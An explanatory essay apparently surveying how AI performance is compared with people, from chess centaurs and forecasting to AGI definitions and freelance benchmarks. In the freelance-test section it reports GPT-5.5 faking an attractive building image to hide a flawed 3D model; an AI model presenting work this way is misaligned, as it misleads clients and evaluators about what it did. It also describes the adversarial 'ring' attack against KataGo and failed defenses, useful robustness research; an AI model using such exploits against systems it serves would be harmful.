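An AI is efficient at a task, relative to certain people, if their advice can't improve its results. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* gives a stricter definition, in which the AI never makes a real error that those people could systematically predict. Its estimates may be wrong, but those people can't tell in advance whether an estimate will be too high or too low. Its choices always serve its own goals at least as well as the best alternative those people can think of.

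Short-term share prices are the usual example of efficient estimates. They are often wrong, but someone who claims to know which large companies will rise by 10% next month is almost certainly mistaken.

Testing whether advice helps requires three scores. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, writes *P*(*H*) for the performance of the human alone, *P*(*A*) for the AI alone and *P*(*H* + *A*) for the two together. It then separates two kinds of gain:

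- Augmentation = *P*(*H* + *A*) − *P*(*H*)
- Synergy = *P*(*H* + *A*) − max{*P*(*H*), *P*(*A*)}

Suppose a doctor scores 60, an AI scores 80 and the doctor using the AI scores 75. Augmentation is 15, so the AI helped the doctor, but synergy is −5, so patients would have been better off with the AI alone. When an AI is efficient relative to doctors, no doctor can have positive synergy with it. A study can't measure synergy unless it also scores the AI alone.

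#### Human-computer teams in chess

Chess players ran this test for about two decades. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which both players could consult a computer. Organizers later held "freestyle" tournaments, open to any combination of people and programs, and human-computer teams became known as centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently came first in the eight main tournaments of 2005 to 2008. The first winners were two amateurs who knew chess software well. Programs were already superhuman at the time, but they were not efficient, because centaurs could still beat them.

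The evidence on move quality is more mixed. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer chess expert Kenneth Regan used a later program, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances and 849 by programs playing alone in the same years. Freestyle teams had 85 of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish's preferred moves most often. But they took slightly less than half of the top places for smallest average error. Many of the computer-only games had longer time limits, which may have reduced the computers' errors.

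Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) lists what people could add:

1. They could point the program toward promising lines of play, so that it wasted less time on bad ones.
2. They could notice where two programs disagreed and make both look deeper.
3. They could decide which moves deserved more time.
4. They could study the opponent's opening moves and prepare a trap.

All of this takes time, and forum users quoted in the post thought that people no longer helped in 90-minute games but still did when they had a day per move. An AI can therefore be efficient at one speed and not at another. In 2017 a program playing alone won a large freestyle tournament and the best centaur came third. This fits Yudkowsky's date of around 2016, though he was unsure of it and asked readers for a citation.

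The second Arbital entry seems to contradict it. According to that entry, even modern chess programs are efficient only relative to ordinary players, because a grandmaster with hours to think may still find a better move. Both claims can be true. A program that makes one correctable mistake in fifty games fails the strict definition, but a human partner who overrules it ten times to fix that mistake will probably make the team worse.

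Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulations show how this happens. They paired Maia, a program that imitates strong club players, with Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. The pair played Stockfish, and whenever they disagreed, a manager program chose between their two moves. When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone scored 40% and Leela alone 35%. With a strong chess program as manager, the team scored 48%, and making that manager much stronger raised the score only to 50%. The team scored 54% with a manager that had learned which partner's move to choose in which positions, and 80% with an oracle that could simulate the rest of the game after each move.

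The researchers then replaced Leela with stronger versions. Once Leela was far enough ahead of its partner, neither of the realistic managers could improve on Leela playing alone, but the oracle still could. The weaker partner still had the better move in a few important positions, but the managers could not tell which ones. Human advice can therefore stop being useful in practice long before people run out of good ideas.

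#### Chess by correspondence

Correspondence chess gives people the best chance to help programs, since players may think for days and use any program they like. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes an earlier win in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. Programs and a published opening guide both favored castling, which led to an endgame where he would be a pawn up but unable to win. He found a rook move that led to a different endgame instead, and won it. He thinks neural-network programs have almost ended this kind of discovery. He won the championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error.

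Draws were even more common in the next final. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws in 136 games. The other ten games were won only because one of the players died, and ten people shared the title.

This is weaker evidence of efficiency than it looks. No program played alone, so there is no *P*(*A*) to compare with. Good play by both sides may also end in a draw almost every time, in which case a human could improve the moves without changing any results.

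One of the last useful human jobs in chess was deciding which program to trust when several disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program can now do this too. Researchers combined up to ten versions of DeepMind's AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

Results outside chess are similar on average. The 2026 review cites a meta-analysis of human-AI experiments in which people generally performed better with AI, but the two together did no better on average than the better of the two alone. The review also notes that as an AI's lead over its human partner grows, the partner has fewer chances to improve the AI's decisions but just as many to make them worse. People can still help by setting goals or handling exceptions, which are different tasks.

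### How long the passage takes

The time from beginner level to the top of the human range has varied from a few years to half a century.

| Task | Beginner | Expert | Best individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | By 1989 (some wins against grandmasters) | 1997 in a match, 2006 by rating |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2015 | 2017 |
| Labeling photographs (ImageNet) | About 2012 (untrained person) | 2015 (trained person) | No champion to compare with |
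| Forecasting world events | No clear date | 2026 | One tournament win in 2026 |

AI Impacts estimates that AI took about 49 years to cross the range of human performance in chess. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts the figure for Go at more than 30 years. According to AI Impacts, AI took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level in the strategy video game StarCraft, and three years to go from untrained to trained human level in image labeling.

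The difference is partly because the range of human skill is much wider at some tasks than at others. A beginner at chess has a rating of about 800, more than 2,000 points below Carlsen's peak, and a 400-point lead is enough for an expected score of 91%. Almost anyone can label a photograph of a cat, so training widens the gap between people much less. It mostly helps them tell apart things like similar breeds of dog. The ImageNet comparison is also less demanding because its "trained human" was essentially one researcher who had practiced.

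Chess programs gained about 43 rating points per year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 per year from then until 2020. At 43 points per year, a program takes about 18 years to go from scoring 10% against a particular player to scoring 90%. These averages show no sign that progress slowed when programs reached the level of the best humans. However, the early ratings are very rough, and AI Impacts could not find the original source for the 1957 figure.

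Go programs played at amateur level for decades before a new method made the rest of their progress much faster. DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation, 4–1 in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0.

Three games are too few to show that AlphaGo was reliably better than Ke Jie, so Grace also considers a newer version, which in October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the one that had played him. If the older version would beat Ke Jie in more than 11% of games, the newer one should beat him in more than half. The calculation assumes that a player's strength is a single number, as Elo ratings do. This is usually a good approximation, but it later failed badly in Go.

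### Mathematics, persuasion and forecasting

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, contestants have nine hours over two days to solve six problems worth seven points each. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced scores of 35 out of 42 on the 2025 problems, the minimum for a gold medal. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI's score was its own claim, based on grading by three former medalists it had recruited. Five students got all 42 points, so these scores put the AI systems level with gold medalists but below the best of them. AI has since solved important open problems in mathematics, so the olympiad result is a poor guide to what it can do now.

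*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The experiments compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from the world championships. The AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practiced for hours and could earn bonuses of £1,000. In the last experiment, which asked people to give real money to Save the Children, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

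Much of the AI's advantage came from providing more information faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and keep its messages to human length. Without those limits, as in an ordinary text chat, the AI was superhuman. Tournament winners and top debaters are a strong human reference, so this is close to single-task superhuman performance in text. The result is weak evidence about persuasion in person, because canvassers normally talk to people face to face, and a text chat takes away their voice, their expression and the awkwardness of refusing someone on the doorstep.

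#### Forecasting

AI has improved quickly at forecasting. When the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched a new benchmark in February, its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and Metaculus projected that AI would pass them in mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had probably matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on its ForecastBench test. Then on September 5 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, while humans came third and fourth.

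Metaculus's projection may have been only slightly off, because it was for ordinary models with a standard prompt. The strongest competitors are specialized systems that combine several models or use paywalled data, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind them.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the AI companies, describes the limits of these results. Parity on ForecastBench means any difference between AI and skilled people was too small for the test to detect, though a larger test might find one. The post describes tournaments as closer to exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests. With hundreds of entrants, the winner also needs some luck. Three AIs in the top five are better evidence than one in first place, but a single season can't establish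 that AI is reliably better than the best individual.

About a year ago, AI was also significantly worse at conditional forecasting questions than at ordinary ones. Most tournament questions are about whether something will happen, while a conditional question is about how likely one event would be if another happened, such as a stock market crash if a certain party won an election. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI was still worse than the top superforecasters. For now, the evidence suggests that AI matches experts on ordinary questions.

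Forecasters are already arguing about efficiency too. Telling the Future says the open question is how much human supervision AI forecasters still need. AI still makes correctable errors. Sometimes it is overconfident, misapplies probability or can't open a web page that a person can read. But as the chess simulations showed, a human supervisor helps only by recognizing which forecasts contain the errors.

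### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

After AlphaGo, volunteers built Go programs that anyone could use, and the strongest, KataGo, soon played far better than human champions. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo was surprisingly easy to beat. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to defeat it. The adversary played a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly and learned whatever made KataGo lose, whereas Go programs usually improve by playing against themselves.

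The adversary's first successful trick exploited the rules for ending a game. KataGo would stop playing when it evaluated the game as won, and the computer scoring rules then gave the game to the adversary. Many Go players objected that this was a technicality, because human players would have agreed that KataGo was ahead. The researchers changed the setup to prevent the trick, and the adversary then found a weakness in how KataGo played.

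In Go, players take turns placing stones, and they capture a group of their opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary built a small, safe group, let KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late to save the ring, and it lost a large number of stones at once. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

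Although the adversary beat KataGo, which had beaten the champions, it was otherwise a terrible Go player, and human amateurs could easily beat it. No single number for strength can describe these results, so Grace's kind of calculation isn't always reliable.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the trick from the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without help from a computer. The attack also worked on other Go programs that the adversary had not trained against, so the problem wasn't just a bug in KataGo.

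#### Attempts to fix it

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses by training a new adversary against each improved program.

| Defense | How it works | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known positions | KataGo's developers added examples of the ring attack to its training | 91% |
| Repeated attack and defense | The program trains against an adversary, a new adversary attacks it, and the cycle repeats | 81% |
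| A different kind of neural network | A vision transformer replaces the network design that Go programs normally use | 78% |

The defenses helped against attacks the programs had already faced, but none stopped the new ones. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, so the programs seem to have learned to recognize particular examples without learning the general principle. A human player would probably understand the trick after losing to it twice. The attackers were still ahead at the end of the 2024 tests, even though making a program robust in one board game, with fixed rules and unlimited practice, should be one of the easier problems of this kind.

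#### Superhuman on average

A program can be superhuman on average and still be weak against someone who looks for its flaws. Average and worst-case scores differ on any task, but an opponent can make rare failures common. The discussion thread *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”* gives the example of an AI that wins 95% of its games when the best human wins 90%. If the 5% it loses are scattered at random, the AI is better than the human. If an opponent can steer the game toward those losses, the AI may lose every time.

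For this reason, one commenter suggests reporting both the highest-ranked person whom the AI beats at least fairly often and the lowest-ranked person who beats the AI most of the time. For KataGo, the first is the world champion and the second is a strong amateur. For the best chess programs, there is no second person to report, because no human beats them most of the time at normal chess.

No human champion has faced an opponent who practiced for millions of games against a frozen copy of their brain, and people might turn out to have similar weaknesses if anyone could test them this way. But these weaknesses matter for AI systems because companies release fixed copies to millions of users, some of whom have a reason to look for flaws and can share what they find. The people in the persuasion study, by contrast, were not trying to trick the AI. A forecasting system that bets on a public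 market is in a harder position than one that answers tournament questions, because other traders can study its bets and wait for the kind of question it gets wrong.

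## Every task: matching one person, then beating every individual

Whether an AI has reached all-task parity depends on its weakest abilities, but announcements and headlines are mostly about its strongest ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists some of what the company's newest models did before their release on November 9. They solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, reports that Fable 5.2 also got the best score so far on a test of ordinary freelance projects, but completed only 41.3% of them to a professional standard.

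Suppose testers subtract a typical expert's score from the AI's score at every task. Headlines report the largest difference, but parity at every task depends on the smallest. Adding a task can't lower the largest difference or raise the smallest. So as people try AI on more kinds of work, its best results will look more impressive while parity looks further away, even if the AI hasn't changed.

A weak ability also limits an AI on work it is mostly good at. For example, a project might have ten steps, where failing any one ruins the result. If the AI gets each of nine steps right 95% of the time and the tenth only half the time, it will complete about 32% of such projects (assuming the failures are independent). Improving the nine good steps to 99% raises this to 46%, while improving only the weak step to 95% raises it to 60%.

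### Four definitions of matching people

AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about *high-level machine intelligence*, which it defines as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore any advantage of simply being human, as in jury service. "Every task" includes physical work, so an AI that wrote perfect contracts but could not lay bricks would not qualify. The definition doesn't specify which workers the machine must beat. Beating typical workers at every task would be a stricter version of all-task parity, while beating the best worker at each task would be closer to the individually superhuman stage.

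A page by AI Impacts (2014) explains why the definition includes cost. An AI that does one person's work for ten billion dollars a year won't replace anyone, though governments would still react to it and it could be dangerous. The page also describes an AI that replaces every hairdresser by offering slightly worse but very cheap haircuts. This AI wouldn't meet the definition, because its haircuts are not better. Many people could therefore lose their jobs well before high-level machine intelligence arrives.

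AI Impacts asks separately about *full automation of labor*, the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

AI researcher Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) replaces the single threshold with a series of them. Ngo calls a system a *t*-AGI if it outperforms the majority of experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert has time *t* for the task. A one-second AGI has to be better at tasks like recognizing objects in images, a one-hour AGI at diagnosing patients or writing short articles, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup or becoming proficient in a new field. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI would have to beat people at basically everything, because people can nearly always split longer projects into parts.

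The time limit applies only to the people, not the AI, and Ngo also sets aside how much computing power the AI uses. He expects that an AI that can do a task at all will rarely need much of the world's computing power. His standard is much stricter than METR's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the one-hour tasks in a set that is mostly software work, while a one-hour AGI beats most experts at most cognitive tasks of that length.

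One reader objected that experts can do a lot in one second if they have prepared for years. He said the physicist Ed Witten could instantly answer many questions about string theory that an AI couldn't. The reader had spent a month or two designing an unusual kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, and could then immediately list the consequences of any design change. Ngo replied that the AI should be compared on the month of research, not on the quick answers that follow it, so this is a task for a one-month AGI. The reader pointed out that summarizing a 10,000-page book also takes a person about a month, and he expected AI to do that far sooner than original research. Ngo agreed that AI will not master all one-month tasks at once. How long a task takes a person is therefore only a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI.

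The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly avoids the term AGI and uses more precise milestones. One is *top-human-expert-dominating AI*, meaning AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The name is a little misleading, because the AI only has to match the best people. This milestone is above all-task parity but just below the individually superhuman stage.

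| Definition | Human reference | Physical work | Cost | Learning a new job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Human workers | Included | Must be cheaper than people | Not mentioned, but arguably one of the tasks |
| Full automation of labor | Human workers | Included | Must be cheaper than people | Not mentioned |
| *t*-AGI | Most experts, with time *t* | Excluded | Ignored | Included once *t* is about a month |
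| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Top experts | Excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but arguably one of the tasks |

The last column matters because the list of jobs keeps changing. Another of Ngo's readers imagined an AI that could do every current profession but could not learn new ones because it lacked the training data. New professions would keep appearing, so people would still have a place in the economy, and an AI that passed a test for full automation of labor when it was built might fail the same test ten years later.

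### Two survey questions, 56 years apart

High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor are nearly the same thing. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. Full automation of labor should therefore become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence.

Researchers' forecasts put it decades later. AI Impacts asked them for the year by which each milestone has a 50% chance of being feasible. The latest round, from December 2024, gave 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for full automation, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the results, which came out in September 2026. The figures for 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers.

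| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 (accounts differ) | 2164 | About 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date to economics, because it interprets full automation as requiring deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts' definition requires only that people *could* build the machines, not that anyone use them. Some respondents may have pictured adoption anyway. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in the definitions and in how they asked the questions may explain part of it.

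A likely reason is that the two questions bring different things to mind. "Every task" sounds like a long list of small, separate problems of the kind AI researchers solve at work, while "any occupation" is more likely to make them think of a surgeon or a judge, and of the parts of those jobs that would be hard to write down as tasks. AI Impacts also asks different participants about the two milestones, so few respondents have to notice the conflict and explain it.

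Even with the definition fixed, the form of the question affects the forecast. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone will have a given chance of happening, such as 50%, and asks others for the chance that it will happen by a given year. Someone with consistent beliefs would give matching answers to both, but differences in how the question is asked can move the forecast by 10 to 15 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The AI Futures Project takes these effects as a sign that most of the experts haven't thought much about the subject.

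The sample is another problem. In the latest round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% responded. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analyzed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

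The surveys are better evidence of how opinion has changed than of when the milestones will be reached. The forecasts for both milestones have moved earlier in each round since 2022, and the gap between them has nearly halved. But the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2061 to 2042 in the eight years between the first survey and the latest. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the latest forecast from 2042 to 2098, almost three times as large a change. The same survey therefore supports either year equally well as the date experts expect human-level AI.

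### What is still missing in late 2026

#### Whole freelance projects

The freelance test that Fable 5.2 took is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced to measure how far success on research-style tests carries over to paid work. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, staff collected 550 projects from experienced freelancers on Upwork and kept 240 that were complete, professional and possible to reproduce. They include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. Half of them took the original freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours.

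An AI agent has to complete the work using the client's brief and files. Human experts then compare the result with the freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the main score, the automation rate, as the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. In one project, the agent must produce a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic images of a bathroom from a scanned plan, photographs and measurements.

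The best automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November. According to Hinchcliffe, the November figure comes from Anthropic's own comparison, in which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. The July figure is also slightly uncertain because evaluators could judge only 218 of Fable 5's 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%.

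The freelance projects are probably hard because of the kind of work they involve rather than their length. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, slightly longer than the median freelance project, but its automation rate on the freelance projects was only about 4%. Many of these projects require the agent to operate design programs and judge how the result looks. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its actual 3D model still had flaws.

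AI was also bad at judging this work. When the evaluators tried replacing human judges with an AI, it scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. To catch the fake picture, a judge had to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, and according to The Decoder, current agents are worst at hands-on use of software. An AI that is weak at a task may therefore also be weak at noticing its own failures.

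It is hard to say how far 41.3% is from parity. If an equally good second freelancer did the same project, experts would presumably prefer each version about half the time, so parity could be as low as 50% plus some allowance for ties. But the evaluators also count work as a pass if a reasonable client would accept it, and most competent freelancers might meet that standard most of the time, so parity could be higher. Giving the projects to a second group of freelancers would settle the question. Even a perfect score would not establish all-task parity, because the test covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out direct contact with clients and work that takes a long time to evaluate.

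#### Long computer tasks and original research

Agents also fail more than half the tasks on another test of long professional work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, all with verifiable outcomes. The top model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 56 of them (45.9%). Its average score was 77.4%, so it seems to have completed most of the work on many of the tasks it failed. GPT-6 Astra, in fourth place, passed only four fewer tasks. Models from four different companies are therefore at about the same level, which suggests that the remaining failures aren't due to one company's mistake.

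In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A test of GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, the papers' writers may have preferred their own approach, and newer models are stronger. Still, the results fit METR's finding that models do worse at tasks that require judgment.

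Together, these tests are strong evidence that no system had all-task parity in November 2026. They are weaker evidence that parity is far away, since the best score on the freelance test rose 16-fold in about a year. That score cannot exceed 100%, so its growth has to slow. The last failures may also be the hardest to fix, in which case extending the trend would be a mistake.

### Does AGI already exist?

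In early 2026 the AI policy writer Dean Ball said that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition, which requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from advanced AI, disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence.

The best argument that AGI exists starts with the term's original purpose. Toner points out that it distinguished general systems from the narrow ones of the time, each of which did a single thing, such as filtering spam. Current models can write software, explain a contract and discuss medieval history, so they are clearly not narrow. They also know more subjects than any person does. No human has expert ability at every cognitive task, so it seems odd to say that an AI lacks general intelligence because it doesn't have that ability.

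The freelance test supports this argument. Its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers, each working in their own field. No single person could do architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis to a professional standard, so one freelancer attempting all 240 projects would probably score well below 41.3%.

The best argument on the other side is that people can learn what they don't know. A freelance animator who takes a job at an architecture firm will be bad at it at first, but may be good a year later. Cotra thinks AI agents still lag behind people at learning on the job and using long-term memory flexibly, and that this explains why they beat experts at self-contained tasks but do worse at long, open-ended projects. She doesn't think a better harness or prompt would fix this. In her view, Opus 4.5 also didn't meet OpenAI's definition, because it couldn't do some useful things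 that people do, such as running a profitable vending machine. That model is now a year old, but the objection applies to any model that doesn't improve with experience as an employee does.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project partly agrees. He is unimpressed by most claims about what current methods can't do, because AI has overcome so many supposed limits in the past ten years. But he finds it plausible that current methods can't learn continually or from few examples. He suggests that an AI company can work around these limits by gathering experience from all the copies of a model at work, which may make up for the model needing more data to learn each thing. The company can also update the model regularly, and the model can keep large collections of notes. A person who learned only through monthly updates and notes would be at a serious disadvantage, but a million copies that shared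 the same updates might not be.

Researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in early October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks different from those it was originally trained on. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed, and another 24.3% expected it within two years, but 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small. Presumably fewer respondents would say that AI can match a person at "virtually every" task, which is a much higher bar than "a wide range".

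Most of this dispute is about definitions, and no experiment will settle what "general" means. AGI exists if the term means a system that is general and about as useful as a professional at many kinds of mental work. It doesn't if the term means all-task parity, because the tests of freelance work and long computer tasks show failures at ordinary work that skilled people do every day. The rest of the dispute is about whether companies can fix the remaining weaknesses by improving current methods or whether AI needs a new way of learning, which more evidence could settle.

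For this reason, Toner and Cotra both recommend arguing about more specific milestones. Cotra's is a self-sufficient population of AI systems, which could keep the power plants running, build new chips and go on copying itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. This requires a huge amount of physical work, so a system with all-task parity, which covers only cognitive tasks, might not be enough. Cotra thinks such a population will more likely than not exist within ten years, and she suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find that prediction absurd.

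### Two ways to beat every individual

An individually superhuman AI is reliably better at virtually every cognitive task than whoever is best at that task. People often switch between this meaning of "better than every individual" and a weaker one, that no single person is as good as the AI overall. The following example uses invented scores for three specialists and an AI.

| | Law | Chemistry | Music | Average |
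|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95 | 40 | 40 | 58 |
| Ben | 40 | 95 | 40 | 58 |
| Chloe | 40 | 40 | 95 | 58 |
| AI | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The AI is better overall than Ana, Ben or Chloe, by 22 points on average, but it is not the best at anything. Each of the three is better than the AI at their own job, so anyone with a legal problem should still go to Ana.

"Better overall" also depends on how much each task counts. If law makes up more than about 73% of the total, with the rest split between chemistry and music, Ana's overall score is higher than the AI's. An AI that scored 96 at all three would be better than everyone at each task, so it would have the highest overall score under any weighting.

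In 2023, Ngo predicted that AI would soon beat any human at writing effective plans for real-world projects. He explained that he meant beating any one person across many domains, not beating the best person in each. For example, he expected an AI to write better plans than any individual could, averaged over all the businesses that have hired the consulting firm McKinsey. A retail expert might still write a better plan for a chain of shops.

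AI in late 2026 may already be better overall than any individual on some broad tests. Fable 5.2 probably outperforms any individual on the Remote Labor Index, if no single freelancer could do more than the 41.3% of projects it did successfully. But specialists still did better work on the other 58.7%, so Fable 5.2 is far from individually superhuman. A company that needs one generalist might choose the AI over any person, but a company that can hire a different specialist for each project would still want people for most of them.

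### How far above people is superintelligence?

The first well-known definition of superintelligence appeared in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The AI in the example doesn't meet this definition, which requires a machine to far surpass the best person at every intellectual task, including the best lawyer at law and the best chemist at chemistry.

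The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Virtually all" excludes narrow systems such as the chess program Deep Fritz, which Bostrom notes is intelligent only at chess. His definition is less specific than Good's about which humans the AI must exceed. An AI that greatly exceeded typical professionals but only matched the best ones would meet a loose reading of Bostrom's definition but not Good's.

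Neither of them specifies how far ahead the machine must be. The AI Futures Project's definition of ASI requires the gap between the AI and the best humans to be at least twice as large as the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If *a* is the AI's score at a task, *b* the best individual's and *m* the median professional's, the condition is *a* − *b* ≥ 2(*b* − *m*).

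| Definition | Tasks | Human reference | Required lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | All intellectual activities | Any person, however clever | "Far" |
| Bostrom (2014) | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans, not further specified | "Greatly" |
| AI Futures Project (2025) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | The best humans | Twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional |

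Under the formula, the AI needs a larger lead at tasks where the best person is further ahead of the median professional. At tic-tac-toe, a champion and an ordinary adult both play perfectly, so both gaps are zero and an AI can qualify with a tie. Under a literal reading of Good's definition, a simple game like this would rule out an ultraintelligent machine, because no machine can far surpass perfect play. Bostrom's "virtually all" also avoids this problem, because it allows exceptions for a few tasks.

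Most tests can't measure a lead like this. If the median professional scores 60 out of 100 and the best individual scores 90, the AI would need to score 150. The formula requires a scale with no upper limit on which equal gaps mean equal differences in skill, and few kinds of work have such a scale.

Chess comes close, because Elo ratings have no upper limit. The best program of 2020 was rated 676 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882. That falls short if the median professional is rated 2500, the minimum for the grandmaster title, because the program would then need a lead of 764 points. It qualifies if the median is 2600, which requires a lead of only 564. Whether a program meets the AI Futures Project's standard therefore depends on who counts as a typical professional, even in chess, where AI has been superhuman for about twenty years.

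## Beating groups of people

No engineer could design a modern airliner alone in one lifetime, but a company with thousands of engineers can do it in about ten years. An AI that is better than the best individual at every part of the job might therefore still lose to the company. Groups can pool their judgments, so one person's mistake doesn't decide the result. They can divide a large job and do the parts at the same time. They can also cover more fields than one person could learn, which matters if a project needs experts in aerodynamics, metallurgy and aviation law.

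### Eleven people and one vote

Suppose 11 people answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. If the majority decides, the group is right whenever at least six of them are:

P = Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(11 − *k*), for *k* from 6 to 11, which is about 0.75

Here C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* people are right. If each of the 11 people is right 60% of the time, the majority is therefore right about 75% of the time. With 101 such people, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published this result in 1785. If each person is right only 40% of the time, however, the majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time.

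The gain depends on people making different mistakes. If all 11 copy their answer from the same newspaper, they effectively have one vote, and the group is right 60% of the time.

Voting can make a group worse than its members. Suppose half the questions are easy and each person gets 90% of them right, while the other half are misleading and each person gets only 30% right. Each person averages 60%. The majority gets nearly all the easy questions right but only about 8% of the misleading ones, or 54% overall.

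The arithmetic of voting is the same for AI as for groups of people. Copies of one model share most of their blind spots, so a majority vote among a million of them removes random errors but keeps any mistake that most of them make.

### Lost effort

People who work together also have to keep one another informed. A team of five contains 10 pairs of people who might need to talk, while a team of 50 contains 1,225. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because the existing staff have to stop and train them.

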